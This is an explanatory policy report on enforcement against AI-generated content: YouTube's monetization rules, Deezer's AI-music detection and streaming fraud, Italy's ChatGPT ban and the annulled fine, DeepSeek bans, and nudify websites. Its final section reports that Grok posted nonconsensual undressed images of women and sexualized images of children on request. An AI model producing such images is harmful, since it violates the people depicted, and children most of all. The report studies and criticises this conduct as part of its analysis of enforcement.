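YouTube shares advertising and subscription revenue with channels in its Partner Program, which has always required "original" and "authentic" content. On July 15, 2025, YouTube updated its guidelines to better identify mass-produced and repetitious videos, which it calls inauthentic. A revision that took effect on July 16, 2026 spelled this out in three categories, as described in TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026):

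- generic or template-based videos that differ little from one another
- "off-putting" or emotionally manipulative videos, such as staged animal rescues
- AI-generated personas who discuss sensitive subjects such as health, law or finance

The first two do not depend on the use of AI. Matt Halprin, YouTube's head of trust and safety, said that AI tools can enhance creativity but also make "content farming" easy.

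The penalty applies to the whole channel. Channels with "excessive amounts" of such material may be removed from the program, according to The Desk's *YouTube clamps down on low-quality, artificial intelligence-generated videos*, although the summaries of the rule give no numerical threshold for "excessive." YouTube has a more developed appeals process than X. Some channels get seven days to appeal before they lose any income, and the general deadline for appealing a suspension is 21 days. A channel that loses its appeal can usually reapply after 90 days.

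Deciding whether a video is generic takes judgment. In the two best-documented cases, journalists found the channels first. In February 2026, Indicator's *Fake verdicts, fake lawyers* identified 24 channels that mainly posted AI-generated courtroom, legal or police body-camera scenes and had over 1.7 billion views combined. Some of the videos carried YouTube's label for synthetic content, but several channels used it inconsistently or not at all. In response, YouTube banned six channels and demonetized four others, according to Indicator's *AI labels* page.

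YouTube banned more channels than it demonetized. A ban is also the harsher penalty, because YouTube forbids people whose channels it terminates from opening new ones and keeps any revenue it still owes them. If all ten channels came from Indicator's list, another 14 on the list kept operating. There appears to be no follow-up on whether the four demonetized channels stopped posting or whether the banned operators returned under other names.

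The other case shows more of what demonetization can do. Two channels, Screen Culture and KH Studio, mixed real film footage with AI-generated scenes to make fake movie trailers. Screen Culture had 12 editors and made 23 versions of a trailer for a single Marvel film, according to Net Influencer. After the trade publication Deadline investigated, YouTube suspended advertising on both channels in April 2025. The channels added words such as "fan trailer" and "parody" to their titles, and YouTube restored their pay. Within months they had dropped the disclaimers, and YouTube removed both channels permanently.

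Losing the money soon led the operators to change their titles but nothing else, and the change did not last once the money was back. YouTube then moved up to a harsher penalty, as in Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid. This is only one case, and the operators ran a business with employees and a known founder, so they had much more to lose than someone with 31 hacked accounts.

Large operations were still active eight months after YouTube's 2025 update. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (March 2026) described 26 channels posting political videos in English and Russian. The channels had similar names and posted near-identical videos, and eight stopped and restarted at the same time. YouTube's rule on mass production could apply to them, though X's rule does not. Their view counts alone do not prove that YouTube was paying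 them all. There appear to be no public figures on how many channels lost pay under the 2025 or 2026 wording, or on whether mass-produced uploads fell.

### Streaming fraud and Deezer's counts

The law firm Venable (2026) explains that music services pool their royalties and divide them according to how often each track is played, so fake plays take money from other musicians. Suppose a service has $1 million to pay out for 250 million genuine streams. A fraudster uploads 10,000 AI-generated songs and has bots play each one 1,000 times. Those 10 million plays would earn about $38,000 from the pool, and no single song would have enough plays to look suspicious.

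Deezer treats AI generation and streaming fraud separately. Its software looks for the usually inaudible traces that music generators leave in a recording. If it finds them, Deezer labels the album as AI-generated and keeps the track out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. The track can still earn royalties when real people play it. Deezer withholds royalties only on streams it judges fraudulent, whether the music is AI-generated or human-made. In July 2026, Deezer (2026) announced that it would also delete AI tracks used for fraud and AI tracks that nobody has played for six months.

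According to Deezer, its detector misses about 2 in every 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human-made ones. On a day when Deezer receives 90,000 of each, the detector would miss about 180 AI tracks and mislabel fewer than nine human-made ones. Deezer licenses the detector to other companies, so it benefits from favorable figures. In a survey Deezer commissioned, 97% of respondents could not pick out the AI songs in a blind test, so listeners could hardly replace the detector.

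Deezer has periodically published its counts of AI uploads. Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* and *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*, and TechCentral.ie's *Music streaming platform Deezer sees tidal wave of AI created uploads* (2026), reported the earlier counts.

| Month | AI tracks a day | Share of new uploads | AI share of all streams |
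|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | – | – |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | – | – |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | – | – |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | about 0.5% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 1–3% |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 1–3% |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | over 50% at peak | 1–3% |

Uploads rose ninefold in 17 months while Deezer was refusing to pay for fraudulent streams. This is probably because an extra AI track costs almost nothing to make and distributors usually send it to many services at once, so Deezer's refusal removes only a small part of what the uploader hopes to earn. Uploads might have grown even faster without the refusal, but there is no comparison group to show this.

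The daily number of AI tracks may have leveled off since. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), a Deezer press release from October 2026, again gave a figure of nearly 90,000 a day. That could be an early effect of the deletions, but the release repeats much of July's text word for word, so the figure may not be a new count. It also put the total from January 2025 to August 2026 at more than 42 million AI tracks, which is more than the other counts add up to. Deezer detected 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025, and 90,000 a day for the next eight months would bring the total to only about 35 million. The larger figure may include older tracks already in the catalog.

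Deezer has a better case on listening. Up to 85% of streams of AI tracks were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% across its whole catalog. If AI tracks get at most 3% of streams and 85% of those are fake, genuine listening to AI music is less than 0.5% of all streams. In April 2026 Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, credited the company's measures with reducing AI-related fraud and payment dilution to a minimum, according to NE Herald's *Shocking shift 44 pct of tracks on Deezer are AI generated*. By the same streaming figures, AI tracks accounted for at most about a third of fraudulent streams on Deezer, so most of the fraud involved other music.

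Some evidence suggests that AI music reaches more people on other services than on Deezer. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. The figure includes people with only one such track and does not show how often they played it. Still, it suggests that AI tracks gain listeners on services that recommend them, or at least do not hide them. Deezer also plans to let users remove AI music from their search results by the end of 2026.

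### Other ways to earn

Demonetization cuts off one source of income, and many creators have several. *Characterizing Alternative Monetization Strategies on YouTube* (Hua et al., 2022) studied popular channels before AI video tools were common. Hua and colleagues found that 61% of the channels had used an outside source of income at least once, such as donations, merchandise or affiliate links, and that 18% of all videos included one. Channels with far-right or misogynistic content used more kinds of outside income, and used them more often, than similar channels did. The researchers therefore doubted that cutting these channels off from YouTube's own payments would be effective.

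Sellers of AI content have similar options. Silverman found AI-generated influencers on Instagram who posted fake photos with celebrities to build a following, then sent their followers to a page on the subscription site Fanvue that sold synthetic explicit content. Meta removed at least a dozen of the accounts. Other people use AI videos to sell questionable health supplements. Sellers like these use social platforms mainly to find customers, so they would lose little if a platform stopped sharing advertising revenue with them. They lose more when their account is closed or they can no longer take payments, which is why some payment companies have cut off "nudify" apps that make fake nude images.

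Withholding payment should work better against streaming fraudsters than it does against video makers. Bots don't buy merchandise or subscriptions, so royalties are the fraudster's only income. But most large services would have to withhold royalties at once. Venable mentions another streaming service that removed 75 million spam tracks in a year.

### Mistaken and unexplained penalties

Creators have complained for years that YouTube takes away their income by mistake and does not explain why. Caplan and Gillespie, in *Tiered Governance and Demonetization* (2020), found that YouTube gave different groups of creators different rules and protections when it penalized them. The current wording could lead to the same complaint, because a creator who makes simple tutorials with a template cannot easily know in advance whether YouTube will consider them generic.

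YouTube responds that the 2026 revision only clarifies existing policy, and that creators who use AI for scripting or editing can still earn money if their videos are original. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) compared platform policies and found that the writing site Medium, the art site Pixiv and Reddit all prohibit earning money from any AI-generated content. Medium asks readers to report AI writing behind its paywall. Its "no AI" rule is easier to understand than a "not generic" rule, but it gives writers less protection because it depends on correctly identifying AI writing and Medium allows no appeal against its decisions.

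Appeals matter because a mistaken penalty usually hurts an honest creator more than a correct one hurts a spammer. Someone with one channel and years of subscribers can lose their living, while someone running 30 interchangeable accounts loses only one of them. YouTube's seven-day window before payments stop reduces that harm for some channels. A similar window for X's war-video rule would not keep fakes online longer, since X leaves the posts up anyway, but it would let people who post fakes keep earning during the first few days, when a war video probably gets most of its views.

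## Italy's suspension of ChatGPT and the fine that followed

The Italian regulator suspended ChatGPT nationwide in March 2023 and fined OpenAI €15 million in late 2024, mostly for conduct before the suspension. Because the same regulator used both methods on the same company, the case allows a fairly direct comparison of what each achieved.

### The order and ChatGPT's return

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, enforces the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In March 2023 ChatGPT had about 1.8 million monthly users in Italy. OpenAI had started selling a paid version the month before, and it also trained its models on users' conversations, so even Italian users who didn't pay were valuable to it.

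On March 20 a bug showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card details. Only about 440 Italians were potentially affected, but the Garante's inquiry went well beyond the bug. According to its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that imposed the later fine, the regulator was also concerned that OpenAI had not properly told people it collected their data, that it had no legal basis for training on that data, that ChatGPT gave out false information about people, and that nothing checked users' ages although the service was meant for people over 13.

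On March 30, 2023, the Garante issued an urgent, temporary order requiring OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. ChatGPT cannot answer someone without processing what they type, so the order amounted to a ban, and OpenAI blocked access from Italy almost at once. The order applied only to OpenAI, not to Italian users.

On April 11 the Garante agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions, some of which are combined here.

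| Condition | Deadline | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how it trains on personal data, and show users the notice before they sign up | April 30 | Published a policy and linked to it from the home, login and sign-up pages |
| Let people object to training on their data, and have false information about them corrected or deleted | April 30 | Added forms for objecting and requesting deletion, and took correction requests while it researched a fix |
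| Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training | April 30 | Switched to "legitimate interest", which does not require consent |
| Ask users their age | April 30 | Asked new users for a date of birth, refused under-13s, and asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm a parent's consent |
| Verify ages properly | Plan by May 31, in use by September 30 | Sent a list of options on May 31 and chose an outside company, Yoti, on September 29 |
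| Run a public information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet, with content agreed in advance | May 15 | Gave a newspaper interview, bought space in two newspapers and put up a web page, without prior agreement |

On April 28, about four weeks after the order, OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy and reported that it had met the conditions due by April 30. The form for objecting to the use of personal data in training was open to users across Europe, so Italy's ban changed the service in other countries too.

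OpenAI did less well on the conditions that fell due after ChatGPT returned. On May 18 the Garante complained that nobody had consulted it about the campaign. OpenAI then offered to arrange television and radio messages, but in June the Garante replied that the plans were below its expectations. These tasks were harder than publishing a notice, and OpenAI cited its small size and the short deadline. But OpenAI also had less to lose by falling short, because the Garante had reserved the right to step in again but did not reinstate the ban.

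### The fine and its annulment

The Garante opened formal proceedings in January 2024, decided on the fine on November 2, and published its decision on December 20. Of the €15 million, €9 million was for the lack of a legal basis, poor transparency and missing age checks. Another €5.68 million was for the failed campaign, and €320,000 was for not reporting the March 2023 data breach to the Garante. The decision also ordered a new six-month campaign.

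The fine totaled 1.58% of OpenAI's 2023 revenue of about €950 million, or about six days' worth. The legal maximum for the most serious violations is 4%, which would have been about €38 million. The fine came to about €8 for each of the 1.8 million Italian users, less than half the price of one month's subscription.

OpenAI appealed, which automatically suspended the campaign order. On March 21, 2025, a court in Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a bank or insurance guarantee for the full amount. On March 18, 2026, the court annulled the whole decision, and its reasoning became public on May 28, according to PPC Land (2026).

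In Tribunale di Roma (2026), the judge accepted the first of OpenAI's ten objections, that Italy had no authority to decide the case. The judge did not need to consider the other nine, and the judgment does not address whether OpenAI broke the law. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company whose EU establishment is in one country answers mainly to that country's regulator for activities that affect several. OpenAI had no such establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so any national regulator could act. But on February 15, 2024, almost nine months before the Garante imposed the fine, the Irish regulator formally recognized OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its EU establishment.

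The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before that date. It had sent Ireland only the complaint about false information, which it regarded as a continuing violation. The judge relied on a 2019 opinion by the European Data Protection Board, the body of national regulators, which concluded that a pending case moves to the new lead regulator unless there is already a final decision. The opinion describes the issue as "mainly" concerning continuing violations, which the judge took to mean that it also covers finished ones. She added that a regulator's authority should not depend on first deciding what kind of violation took place.

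Lawyers disagree about what happens to the case now. In its commentary *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take it up. Legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga doubt that it can. In *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), they argue that Ireland's authority comes from OpenAI's establishment there, which did not exist when the violations took place. If they are right, no regulator can punish OpenAI for how it launched ChatGPT.

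Their argument looks strongest for the data breach, because OpenAI's 72-hour deadline for reporting it passed the day before the company incorporated its Irish subsidiary. A single first-instance judge issued the judgment, and the Garante could still appeal when the reasoning appeared.

### What the ban and the fine each obtained

The ban got OpenAI to make most of the required changes within about four weeks. The fine came 19 months after the ban, and so far OpenAI has neither paid it nor run the public information campaign ordered with it.

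That comparison is slightly biased against the fine, because the Garante had already ordered the corrections in 2023. Apart from the new campaign, the 2024 decision mostly punished past conduct. The fine might still have deterred other companies, but there is no way to tell from a single fine that was later overturned.

The ban probably determined what OpenAI changed and made it happen much sooner. The changes OpenAI reported in April match the Garante's list point by point and came two days before the deadline. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) probably goes too far in arguing that, without regulatory pressure, OpenAI would neither have made the changes nor set up in Europe. OpenAI had drafted a privacy impact assessment by February 24, 2023, and it incorporated its Irish subsidiary six days before the ban.

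The two penalties also differ in who bears the burden during a dispute. OpenAI lost its Italian users when it complied with the ban, and regained them only after making changes. It kept operating after the fine, and the court let it keep its money, apart from the cost of the guarantee.

In Becker's terms, the expected sanction depends partly on the chance that a fine survives in court. PPC Land reports that nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced since 2018 has been annulled or is still being contested. Many of the contested fines may stand, but a company would be right to discount the announced amount.

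The Rome judgment widens this gap. A foreign company can now escape a pending fine by getting an EU subsidiary recognized before the regulator reaches its final decision. It has less protection against an emergency order, because the judge listed urgent provisional measures among the exceptions to the one-stop shop. Such measures can last up to three months, about three times as long as ChatGPT was offline in Italy.

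### Did Italians keep using ChatGPT?

People can easily get around a block like OpenAI's with a VPN. The first study of the ban, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), estimated how many more Italians looked for such tools. It used data from other EU countries to estimate what Italy's figures would have been without the ban, and compared these with the actual figures.

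On the first working day of the ban, Google searches in Italy about VPNs were 52 points higher than expected, on a scale where 100 is the peak. The increase faded over the next three days and averaged about 21 points for the week. Use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, hardly changed overall, but the number of people connecting through Tor bridges, unlisted entry points that are harder to block, rose by about 9%.

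These figures show that some people tried to get around the block, but not how many of the 1.8 million users succeeded. People who searched for a VPN may not have used one, and the researchers could not get daily data on VPN use. Many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on work devices, so evasion was probably more common at home.

Kreitmeir and Raschky also reported that the output of Italian software developers fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban. This finding is narrow because it covers only those two days and users of GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. They applied difference-in-differences to over 8,000 GitHub users, with Austria and France as the comparison group.

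The chance that a developer published a software release on a given day, normally about 2.4%, halved only among people who listed a company or other organization on their profile. Three other measures of their activity did not change significantly, and no measure changed significantly among developers who listed no organization. About 960 Italians in the sample listed an organization, so the drop amounts to around two dozen fewer release days than expected. The researchers found no effect after those two days.

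*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaces the earlier version of the study and drops the claim. It covers over 36,000 developers, adds Spain to the comparison, and looks at four working days before and after the ban instead of two. Its main measure is whether a developer did any productive work on GitHub that day, such as submitting code. The ban had no significant overall effect on that measure, though Italian developers closed fewer issues (bug reports and tasks).

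Less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to be active in the first two working days, and projects accepted more of their proposed changes. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT had been giving novices faulty code that took time to fix, though they say it may just have been a distraction.

A third study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), reached nearly the opposite conclusion about novices. It followed 88,022 developers for the eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks of the ban and the four weeks after it.

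| Study | Countries | Period compared | All developers | Less experienced developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Italy, Austria, France | 2 working days before and after | Releases down about 50% among those listing an organization | – |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Italy, Austria, France, Spain | 4 working days before and after | No significant change in output | About 10% more active for two days |
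| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | Italy, France, Portugal | 8 weeks before, 4 during, 4 after | Output down 6.4% | Output down 15.2% |

Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. Kreitmeir and Raschky counted anyone who joined GitHub in 2017 or later as less experienced, about half of their sample, while Bonabi and colleagues looked at the newest quarter. Bonabi and colleagues also measured how much people did, not just whether they were active. In their weekly figures, output was clearly lower in the first week, by about 8%, but not in the second or third, and the fall in the fourth was only marginally significant. The ban probably reduced developers' output slightly at most, and its effect on beginners is unresolved.

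Bonabi and colleagues also checked whether developers had switched to other tools. They say Google's and Anthropic's chatbots were not yet available in Europe, although Kreitmeir and Raschky say these were accessible. GitHub Copilot, a paid coding assistant, was available. If many developers had switched to it, the ban should have done less damage in programming languages that Copilot supported well. The drop was 5.2% in those languages and 8.5% in others, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

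Their check for VPN use is weaker. They repeated the analysis for the first week alone, assuming that few people had set up a VPN by then, but searches for VPNs jumped that week.

### Use where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT

Italy's ban lasted four weeks, which is too short to show how well a block holds up over time. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, studied how often scientists used ChatGPT to write the abstracts of preprints, which are papers posted online before formal publication. They looked at countries such as China, Russia and Iran, where ChatGPT has been unavailable since its launch.

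To detect this, they took abstracts written before ChatGPT existed and had ChatGPT polish them. They then trained a program to tell the two versions apart, partly by words that early ChatGPT overused, such as "delve". The program outperformed two commercial AI detectors, including on 70 published papers whose authors had declared using AI.

By August 2023, the detector flagged about 22% of preprints from China, compared with 11% from countries where ChatGPT was available. The gap was not significant in the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch. Over the longer period, the share of preprints flagged was higher in restricted countries by 7.9 percentage points in biology and medicine, and by 2.2 points on a server that mainly covers physics, mathematics and computing.

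The study does not show that restrictions increase use. Scientists who aren't native English speakers have more reason to use ChatGPT, so demand in China may have been higher to begin with. To test this, Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and still found no sign that use was lower where ChatGPT was restricted. But over 80% of the preprints from restricted countries came from China, so the result mostly concerns one country. The restrictions were also in place from the start, so there is no earlier period to compare with.

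The detection method checks only abstracts, so it misses scientists who used ChatGPT just for coding or reading. It flagged 2% to 4% of preprints from before ChatGPT existed, so some of its later detections are also false. Other chatbots may account for some of the later use, and scientists may be more determined than most people to get around a block.

OpenAI also chose many of these restrictions itself. The researchers defined access by OpenAI's list of supported countries, and early users needed an internet address and phone number from one of them. China added restrictions of its own. The study is therefore largely about OpenAI refusing to serve a country, whereas in Italy the government made OpenAI leave when it was willing to stay. People in restricted countries could buy ready-made accounts and foreign phone numbers, or connect through someone else's server. In July 2024 OpenAI tightened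 its blocking after continuing to detect traffic from China.

A ban that people can get around can still achieve one purpose while failing at another. If the aim is to keep people from using a service, every workaround is a failure. But the Garante wanted OpenAI to change its practices, and OpenAI did so even though some Italians were still using ChatGPT.

### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot app that had millions of downloads within days (Garante, 2026). The Garante asked the two companies behind the app what data they collected and where they stored it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them. On January 30 the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores around that time. The ban was still in force in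 March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum.

South Korea imposed a milder measure on DeepSeek. In mid-February 2025 its privacy regulator had the company suspend new downloads, but existing users could keep using the app and the website stayed open. This resembles a Reddit quarantine. DeepSeek had already appointed a local representative and acknowledged that it had not paid enough attention to Korean privacy law.

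The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to another Chinese company without their consent. DeepSeek stopped doing so and revised its privacy policy, and downloads resumed on April 28, a little over two months after the suspension. (South Korean ministries and several other governments also barred DeepSeek from official devices.)

The Korean measure was gentler but secured more cooperation from DeepSeek. This may be because it gave the company a way to get the measure lifted, though Italy had also offered OpenAI one. The bigger difference was probably that DeepSeek was willing to comply with Korean law but denied that EU law applied to it.

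### When a ban gives a regulator leverage

A national ban pushes a provider to change only if the market is worth more to it than the changes would cost. For example, a company that expects to earn €10 million a year in a country will make changes that cost €2 million, but if it expects to earn only €1 million, it will probably leave. Workarounds also reduce the pressure. If half of the company's customers keep paying through VPNs, the ban costs it only half as much.

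The changes cost OpenAI little, since they were mostly notices, forms and a question about age. If other countries had copied the ban, OpenAI could have been shut out of much of Europe. Regulators in Spain, France, Poland and Germany opened inquiries that spring, and in April the European Data Protection Board set up a task force on ChatGPT.

DeepSeek's app was free, so it probably had little Italian revenue to lose. It also had a reason not to give way, because accepting that EU law applied would have weakened its position with other regulators. About a dozen in Europe are investigating it in parallel. Christakis and Monga point out that, on the Rome court's reasoning, DeepSeek could defeat every pending case by setting up an EU subsidiary just before one of these regulators issued a fine. But a subsidiary would also give European regulators a company within the EU to act against.

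The Irish regulator has had similar success, without fines, with two companies already well established in Europe. The Cross-Border Data Forum reports that in June 2024 Meta agreed to pause its plans to train AI on European users' public posts. Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices, better ways to object and steps to remove identifying details. In August 2024 the regulator asked Ireland's High Court for an urgent order against X, which was using European posts to train its chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently.

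Italy's DeepSeek ban did not change the company's practices, and it could not stop Italians from using DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek publishes the models for anyone to download, so Italians can run them on their own computers or use them through another company's service. Their data then need not go to DeepSeek, which meets the Garante's privacy concern. But the ban would have achieved very little for a regulator that objected to what the models can do.

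## Nudify tools and Grok: bans, payment cut-offs and country blocks

Nudify tools use AI to turn an ordinary photograph of a real person, usually a woman or girl, into a fake sexual image without that person's consent. Nearly two hundred known websites sell these images, and most have owners who hide their names. For some weeks around the start of 2026, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, also produced them on request. X restricted Grok within about two weeks of the resulting outcry, but most of the leading websites are still online despite lawsuits, app removals and now an EU-wide ban.

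### The websites and their traffic

Most nudify websites give away a few images and then sell credits or subscriptions, with prices starting at about $1 an image, according to ISD's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026). In March 2026 ISD found 181 such sites. Together they had an estimated 40.1 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. Of the 163 sites accessible from the UK, only two checked that visitors were adults.

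Indicator has made the best-known estimate of what the business earns, in an analysis of 85 sites led by the researcher Santiago Lakatos. Wired reported the total in July 2025 as up to $36 million a year, or at most about $420,000 per site on average. A few large sites probably take most of the money. One site in ISD's sample claims to have paid more than $2.6 million to people who referred customers, at up to 40% of what those customers spent. The claim is also an advertisement, but if it is true, those customers spent at least $6.5 million.

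Several groups have counted visitors, and it is tempting to line their figures up as a trend.

| Source | Sites | Period | Estimated traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphika | 34 | one month in 2023 | over 24 million unique visitors |
| Lakatos | 85 | monthly average, first half of 2025 | 18.5 million visitors |
| Indicator | 10 | October 2025 | over 10 million visits |
| ISD | 181 | monthly average, December 2025 to March 2026 | 40.1 million unique visitors |
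| ISD | 10 | monthly average, December 2025 to February 2026 | about 54 million visits |
| Agora Digitale Transformation | 10 | October 2026 | over 38 million visits |

Graphika is a social network analysis company, and Agora Digitale Transformation is a German think tank. The three ten-site rows are not a series, because each group chose its own ten sites, so they don't show that traffic quintupled in the winter of 2025–26 and then fell by almost a third. ISD also included face-swap tools, photo editors and clothes-changing apps that lacked safeguards, and many of their visitors may have come for something harmless. Some rows count visits and others count people, and one person can make many visits. The ISD figures are also modeled estimates from a web analytics company, with no data for 21 of the 181 sites.

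Comparisons within one group's sample are safer. Indicator found that visits to ten leading nudify sites rose by 4% in the six months to October 2025. Over roughly the same period, one of the ten, a site that often appears in news reports, more than doubled its traffic to 1.98 million visits. It gained about a million visits while the whole group gained only about 400,000, so the other nine must have lost visits overall. Some customers may have been displaced from weaker sites to a stronger one, although visit counts cannot show who moved.

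### Lawsuits and closures

In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudify websites. His office said the sites had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. By June 2025 ten of them had gone offline or stopped serving California, and one operator, Briver LLC, had agreed to pay $100,000 and stop offering the service.

This is a good result for a city government taking on anonymous companies around the world. But blocking visitors from California costs an operator little and is easy to reverse. The expected sanction for the rest of the industry is also small. For example, an operator that makes $400,000 a year and runs a 5% annual risk of a $100,000 penalty would have an expected penalty of $5,000 a year. At that risk, the penalty would have to be $8 million to outweigh a year's income, and nobody could collect that much.

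Many operators structure their businesses in ways that make collection even harder. ISD identified 14 companies behind the sites, registered in places including Argentina, Hong Kong and the Seychelles. None had both a single country of registration and transparent ownership. One of the busiest sites had registrations in England and Belize and terms of service under Estonian law. The company that took customers' money was separate from the one that provided the service.

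British regulators have the same difficulty with all kinds of overseas websites. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter to a House of Lords committee from the head of online safety at the UK regulator Ofcom, explains that fines are hard to recover from foreign sites with no British assets. Ofcom can ask a court to make other companies withdraw their services from a site or block it, but only while the site is still breaking the rules. An unpaid fine alone is not enough. A site can therefore block British users, ignore the fine and later reopen to them. Griffiths also asked for clearer powers to extend a court order to copies of a blocked site without going back to court.

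MrDeepFakes, the largest website for sharing deepfake pornography, shut down for good in May 2025 after a company it depended on stopped serving it. The site needed an audience and a large library of videos, and both were difficult to rebuild, as they were for the Reddit communities that moved to their own sites. Indicator counts the closure as progress against the spread of deepfake pornography, but found that the material was as easy as ever to make. A nudify site needs a working image model and a way to take payment, but it doesn't depend on a community.

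### Payments, hosting, app stores and search

Few operators can be sued successfully, so most proposals now focus on chokepoints. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that some chokepoints are much better places to intervene than others.

Cutting off payments looks like the obvious first step, because the operators are in business for the money. ISD's automated scan of 181 sites found references to Square on 39, Stripe on 25 and PayPal on 20. It did not check whether these payment options worked, and found no evidence that the companies knew about them. ISD looked more closely at 28 sites and found that apparently ordinary card payments went through cryptocurrency intermediaries, so the customer's bank may see only a purchase of cryptocurrency and have no reason to stop it. Some sites also take Telegram Stars, a currency that people buy through Apple's or Google's app stores and spend inside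 the messaging app Telegram.

Because of these workarounds, cutting off card payments no longer closes a site, but it probably makes paying more awkward. A teenager acting on impulse is more likely to give up than a regular customer. Nobody seems to have measured how many sales a site loses when its card payments stop, which would be a better measure of the effect of payment cut-offs than any count of logos on websites.

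Hosting is more concentrated than payment. About 58% of ISD's sites used Cloudflare, which speeds up websites and shields them from attack, and another 16% used the hosting company Vercel. Lakatos found Amazon or Cloudflare behind 62 of 85 sites, and Google's sign-in button on 53. Among the 28 sites it studied closely, ISD also found at least 12 groups whose sites apparently shared an operator, so removing one site often leaves another from the same operator online.

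ISD thinks action by a few providers could disrupt much of the industry, but warns that operators can quickly switch providers unless several act together. Parler needed several weeks to return after Amazon dropped it, but a nudify site is much smaller and easier to move. Telegram has the same problem with bots that make fake nudes in its chats. ISD found 36 of them, and some had instructions for users on where to go if Telegram removed the bot.

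Pressure has worked most clearly on app stores. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a campaign group, reported 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's App Store that could undress women in photographs. The apps had 705 million downloads and had earned $117 million, though many of the downloads may have been for other features, since some are general photo apps that can be misused this way. Google and Apple removed most of the apps. ISD still found many in March by searching for common terms, but found none when it repeated the searches in June.

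It is hard to say how much of this came from bad publicity and how much from the law. Both stores already prohibited such apps. A new British law making it a crime to supply nudification tools received royal assent on April 29, between ISD's two searches, though ISD does not link the law to the change. ISD only checked whether apps appeared under the same search terms, and photo editors that do not advertise the feature can still be misused. The websites also kept running. But two companies control most of what people can install on their phones and know who their developers are, so a banned app cannot simply come back the next day under a different address.

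ISD's breakdown of 161 million visits to the ten busiest sites between December 2025 and February 2026 shows where else intervention could matter.

| Route to the site | Visits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Typed address, bookmark or other direct visit | 84.5 million | 52.5% |
| Unpaid search results | 40.3 million | 25% |
| Links on other websites | 26 million | 16.1% |
| Social media | 5.8 million | 3.6% |
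| Display advertising | 4.4 million | 2.7% |

Advertising has received much of the attention, with reason. Indicator found more than 25,000 ads for nudify tools on Meta's platforms in 2025, and at least 9,156 of them ran after September 10, three months after Meta had announced a crackdown. But removing all such ads from every platform would directly cut visits to the sites by only about 3%. The total loss would be larger, because some people who now type in the address first saw it in an ad. Links in search results bring nine times as many visits as ads. ISD found that simple searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo returned links to the tools on the first page. By contrast, all six AI chatbots it asked for a list of nudify apps, including Grok, refused.

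None of these measures reaches people who make the images on their own computers with free, openly published image models, because they pay nobody and need no host or app store. Such users are probably a minority, since the method takes some technical knowledge, but one skilled person can make images for many others. ISD describes communities, mostly on the forum 4chan, that share guides and fulfill requests from people who lack the skills.

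### Grok in January 2026

Grok was a much easier target because it had a known owner, paying customers, and business in nearly every country that objected to it. In late 2025, people on X began replying to women's photographs and asking Grok to undress the women, and Grok posted the results in public. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports at least 23,000 sexualized images of children, a figure that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample.

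X and xAI stood to gain attention and subscriptions. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users in the last quarter of 2025, and its makers advertised a "spicy" mode for making videos. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. She argues that the missing safeguards were a commercial choice, made for speed, edginess and market value.

X first tried to put the penalty on its users. At the start of January its safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it, as Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reported. The tool itself did not change. Then events moved quickly:

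- January 9: X limited Grok's image tools to paying users.
- January 10–11: Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok.
- January 12: Ofcom opened an investigation into X.
- January 14: X announced safeguards against edits that undress real people, which applied to paying users too.
- Mid-January: the Philippines also blocked Grok.
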